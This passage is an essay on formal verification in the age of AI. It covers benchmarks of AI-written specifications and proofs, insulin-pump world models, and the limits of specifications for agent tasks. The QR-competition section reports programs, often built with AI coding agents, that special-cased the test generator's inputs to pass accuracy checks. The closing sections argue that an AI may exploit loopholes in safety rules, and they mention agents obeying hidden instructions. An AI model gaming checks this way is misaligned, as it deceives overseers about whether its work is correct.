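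The proof did protect the part it covered. In GCC, a widely used compiler, 49 of the 79 bugs that Yang and colleagues found were in the middle section, which rewrites code to make it faster. They found no such bugs in CompCert after using about six years of processor time to search for them.

Six years later, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data. They found 16 bugs:

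| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 2 | A check that could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool that could report success for an incorrect program |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server that crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
| The protocols for keeping the copies consistent | 0 | None, after more than eight months of searching |

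One of the 11 involved code that a tool had generated from a verified function. The function's logic was correct, but the generated code ran out of memory when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof did not cover memory use.

The other specification bug resembles the sorting example. A network can deliver the same message twice, so IronFleet, one of the three systems, ignored duplicates. Without that protection, a request to pay $50 could take $100 from an account. But the specification did not require the protection, so when Fonseca and colleagues switched it off by changing seven lines, the verifier still accepted the program. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this property. A verifier cannot settle this disagreement over what the specification should require.

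Fonseca and colleagues then built a tool that automatically disables pieces of a program and reports whether the verifier detects the change. This measures how much a specification can catch, just as planted errors would measure how much human readers catch.

### When AI writes the specification too

AI systems can now write the specification, the code and the proof, but not equally well. *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025) reported that models given a formal specification and asked to supply the code and proof succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean and 82% in Dafny, a language whose verifier automates more of the proving.

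Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, tested each job separately on 1,006 programming-contest problems in the language Rust. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had these success rates on its first attempt:

| Job | Success |
|---|---|
| Write code from the problem description | 97.5% |
| Write a specification from the description | 57.2% |
| Prove that given code meets a given specification | 13.8% |
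| Do all three from the description | 6.8% |

The proof score dates from May and is probably obsolete. In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) applied a Lean-based tool to the same problems. A low proof score is also the least dangerous weakness in the table, because the verifier rejects failed proofs but can't reject a specification for omitting something.

People miss such omissions too. Human experts had reviewed every specification in VeriContest for completeness. Xie and colleagues then turned most of the postconditions into small programs and ran them on outputs known to be wrong. This exposed 60 incomplete postconditions, about 6% of the total. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. Its specification would have accepted −9 and −8.

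*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,716 Rust programs with AI-written specifications. Those that the verifier accepted went through three more checks, which looked for trivial specifications, ran test cases and tried to prove each specification equivalent to a reference version. Only 42.3% passed all three without a warning. In one task, the program had to return a shortest list from a collection. The AI's specification required the right length but not that the list come from the collection, so given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and still meet the specification.

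The true share of good specifications may be higher than 42.3%, because failing to prove two specifications equivalent does not show that they differ, and some of the references were suspect. Screening had singled out 61 references, and reviewers marked 36 of them as probably defective. After the team repaired one reference, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had failed to match it were equivalent to the repaired version.

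A program can also count as "verified" when the verifier had almost nothing to check. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method that writes programs in Dafny and then translates them into Python. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on one standard set of problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so it checked little more than that they were well formed and would finish. The example in the method's instructions had no postcondition either, so the model was following its instructions. Vempaty and colleagues' own method requires a separate specification, but 11% to 15% of its verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests.

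### Specifications copied from the code

A model that sees the code before it writes the specification may repeat the code's mistakes. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 incorrect C programs and descriptions of what each program should do, without mentioning that the programs were wrong. Verification should fail when the specification is faithful, but each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs.

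Outright false assurances were much rarer. With GPT-5.5, 33 of the 903 wrong programs passed verification. In 27 of them, the model had written the program's mistake into the specification, and in the other 6 the specification was too weak to expose it. Wang, Chen and colleagues had switched off the models' reasoning mode, so current systems can probably do better than these numbers suggest.

One of their correct programs shows how copying the code makes a specification easier to verify. The problem describes a diamond-shaped figure that starts as one cell and gains a layer at each step, and the program returns the number of cells as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it specified that the result must equal 2n(n − 1) + 1, and the verifier accepted this immediately. When it was also given the problem, it specified that the figure starts with one cell and gains 4(n − 1) cells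 at step n. This specification is much closer to the problem's description, but the verifier could not prove that the program's formula satisfies it.

Anyone who keeps only the specifications that verify would keep the copy, even though it would also have verified if the formula had been wrong.

### De Moura's case for writing specifications

De Moura argues in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that as AI takes over writing code, specification becomes the engineer's main job. Writing down what a system must do forces people to think about it, and he considers writing a specification easier than writing an efficient program. As a shortcut, he suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For sorting, this program could repeatedly take out the smallest remaining number. An AI then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give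 the same output.

This would rule out every useless function in the sorting table. But it also forces the fast program to match the slow one on choices that nobody cares about. If two lists tie for shortest, for example, both programs have to return the same one.

De Moura's main example is zlib, a widely used compression library. Kim Morrison had Claude rewrite it in Lean with little guidance and prove that decompressing compressed data returns the original, at every compression level. The theorem assumes that the data is smaller than a gigabyte. De Moura attributes this restriction to how the AI built its proof, and anyone who reads the theorem's statement can see the restriction.

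A reader could more easily overlook what the theorem leaves out. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it. The Lean version also passed zlib's existing tests, which check many properties on a few inputs. People who oversee software need such tests as well as the theorem, because the theorem covers only one property, though it does so for every input.

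De Moura adds that attempting a proof exposes hidden assumptions. While verifying a protocol called Rabia, a group at the National University of Singapore found that an earlier verification contained an inconsistency two other tools had missed.

He accepts that some specifications involve values as well as engineering, because somebody has to decide what "correct" means for a voting system or a medical device. He thinks a public, formal specification at least lets other people inspect that decision. He suggests that AI explain the specification in plain language to those who can't read it, although a model's explanation can hide the error a reader needs to see.

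### Proofs about the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparable guarantees about what AI systems do outside a computer. The approach requires a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that holds relative to the world model.

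A simplified insulin pump shows what such a proof would cover. Let g be a patient's blood sugar in the usual European units, m the rise from food, d the dose of insulin and s the amount by which one unit of insulin lowers blood sugar. The world model is

next level = g + m − s·d, with m ≥ 0 and s ≤ 3.

The safety specification requires that the level never fall below 4. Whenever the current level g is above 4, the pump gives a dose d = (g − 4)/3. The lowest possible next level is then g − 3 × (g − 4)/3 = 4, so the pump is provably safe.

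Suppose exercise makes the patient more sensitive to insulin, so that s is 5. At a level of 10 the pump gives 2 units, and the formula puts the next level at 10 − 10 = 0, which would be fatal. The proof is still valid, but the assumption that s ≤ 3 was wrong. This illustrates Fetzer's old point that a proof relates formal objects only to each other.

Andrew Dickson raised this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that strong guarantees about the physical world would need far better models and measurements than anyone can expect to have soon, especially where biology or human behaviour is involved. Errors in verified software give his argument some support. CompCert's processor model lacked a size limit, and one of the distributed systems relied on a false assumption about how requests arrive. Both errors concerned environments that engineers had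 designed and documented, and no such documentation exists for a patient.

Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. A cautious designer could allow for values of s up to 10, though this would mean smaller doses and slower treatment. The pump could also check for readings that the model rules out and switch to a simpler backup if one occurs. This works for dangers that people can describe and measure in advance, such as low blood sugar.

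Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, addresses a different obstacle, the difficulty of proving things about a neural network. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, he suggests having the AI write out what it has learned as ordinary code, which is easier to verify. He conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be extracted this way. In his plan, people still write the specification.

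Automated proving has improved quickly since 2024. In *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol proved 31 of 70 claims about formal models of 12 real computer systems. Those models describe designs that people control. Better provers do little to answer Dickson's objection, which is about whether the formal model is right.

### Work that arrives without a statement

Much of what people ask AI to do has no specification. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of AI agents a topic or a whole field, access to the literature and an instruction to keep making useful progress. Within weeks, the agents produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimate that a full review would take them months.

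Lean can shorten some of that review. If a draft derives a formula from stated equations, people can check the formula's statement and leave the derivation to the kernel. But for a paper on catalysis, they also have to judge whether the equations describe a real catalyst, whether the result is new, and whether it is useful. No program can check work against the agents' instruction to make "real, correct, useful progress."

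This gap already takes up researchers' time. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Of those who save time by using AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

Long agent tasks are a mixed case. Erik Meijer, a computer scientist, proposes in *Return of the Theorem* (2026) that no AI agent should take an action until a program has proved it safe. He wants to stop agents from leaking data, making unauthorized purchases or obeying instructions hidden in the text they read. A company could require that an agent that books travel never spend more than $1,000 or send a passport number outside the company. A program can check each planned action against such rules before the agent carries it out.

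These rules limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't define success. An agent can follow both and still book a $900 flight to the wrong city. An agent that does nothing also follows both, just as an empty list always counts as sorted. Somebody still has to supply the facts the rules depend on, such as which addresses belong to the company.

Advice fits the comparison with machine-checked proofs worst. Someone who asks whether to accept a job in another country may get a 300-word answer. A complete account of what they want from their life would be far longer, and they may not know all of it. They can read the advice in a minute, but judging whether it is true and suits them is hard, and a formal statement would not remove the need for that judgment.

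### What has to hold for the bargain to carry over

People can skip a proof in mathematics because four conditions hold together:

1. The statement is much shorter than the work.
2. People share the definitions it uses.
3. It covers everything they want.
4. The checker accepts only work that meets it.

Software specifications are often not much shorter than the code they describe. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line, though any proof would probably be enormous. In VeriContest, the median program has 33 lines and the median specification has 26, so reading the specification instead of the code saves only about seven lines. The proof still adds certainty because it covers every input. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports a median specification length of 16 lines in DafnyBench, which includes many textbook programs, and 117 lines in SWE-Proof,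 which uses changes to real software projects. Yanahama and Sannai's cryptography project had the same problem.

Shared definitions are common in some kinds of software and rare in others. Programmers agree on what a sorted list is, but two departments of one company may disagree about who counts as an active customer, and they cannot settle that by using a shared library.

In a recent competition, only the fourth condition failed. The competition asked for fast programs for QR factorization, a standard way of splitting a table of numbers into two simpler ones, and set exact limits on error. Many entrants used AI coding agents. The winning program was 107 times faster than the reference version, and the top five programs passed every accuracy test. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, then ran these five programs on 1,050 more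 cases from the organizers' own generator. The winner failed 155 cases and the other four failed between 3 and 357, while the reference version passed them all.

Four of the five programs contained code that recognized the kinds of input the generator produced and handled them differently. The requirement was short and clear, but the organizers had checked it only on a small sample. A proof that the error stays within the limits on every input would have ruled this out. Fountoulakis and colleagues are building a Lean library of numerical analysis partly for that reason. They think their field suits the approach because it already has published standards and trusted older programs to compare with.

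Applied to the kinds of work in this section, the conditions give roughly these results:

| Work | Short statement | Shared definitions | Complete account | Sound checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of a well-known conjecture | Usually | Mostly, through Mathlib | Yes, for people who only want to know whether it is true | Yes |
| Faster version of an old program | The old program can replace it | Yes | For outputs, but not speed or secrecy | Yes |
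| New software | Often close to the length of the code | Some | Rarely | Yes, for what people specify |
| Control of equipment | Sometimes | In engineering, less so in medicine | For dangers known in advance | Only relative to the world model |
| Long agent task | For rules about what to avoid | Within one organization | No | For rules about recorded actions |
| Research report | Only for its theorems | Within a field | No | For its mathematics |
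| Advice | No | No | No | No |

### Two views of what is left over

Optimists argue that people should specify what they can, let machines check it, and spend the time saved on the rest. They can point to good results from partial specifications. An eight-month search of three distributed systems found no protocol bugs, which are common in ordinary distributed systems.

The verified part can also grow. After Csmith exposed bugs in CompCert's front end, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover some of that code. A rule can be valuable without being complete. If a hospital could prove that its AI agent never sends patient records outside the building, it would prevent one serious kind of harm, even if the agent did its job badly. Such proofs would also be reusable, so many hospitals could rely on the same checked software.

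The skeptical view is that the most important requirements are hard to specify, and that checking only the others can make matters worse. The hospital's rule depends on what counts as a patient record. A list of forbidden files would not stop an agent from sending a summary that leaves out the patient's name but still identifies the patient. An AI that works hard to pass a check may find such loopholes faster than the people who wrote the rule, as the specially treated inputs in the QR competition suggest.

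People also discover what they want by seeing what they asked for. They reject the first version of a program even though it meets their request, because seeing it makes them want something else. No specification written beforehand could have included that judgement. The word "verified" may also persuade people to look less closely at everything the proof left out, instead of using the time it saved to check those parts.

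The two sides could test part of their disagreement on agents. Researchers could collect incidents in which an AI agent did damage, describe each task to people who had not heard about the incident, and ask them to write safety rules for it. They could then measure what share of the incidents those rules would have stopped. A high share would favour writing rules and proving that agents obey them. If most of the damage came from actions nobody had thought to forbid, people would still have to watch what the agents do.
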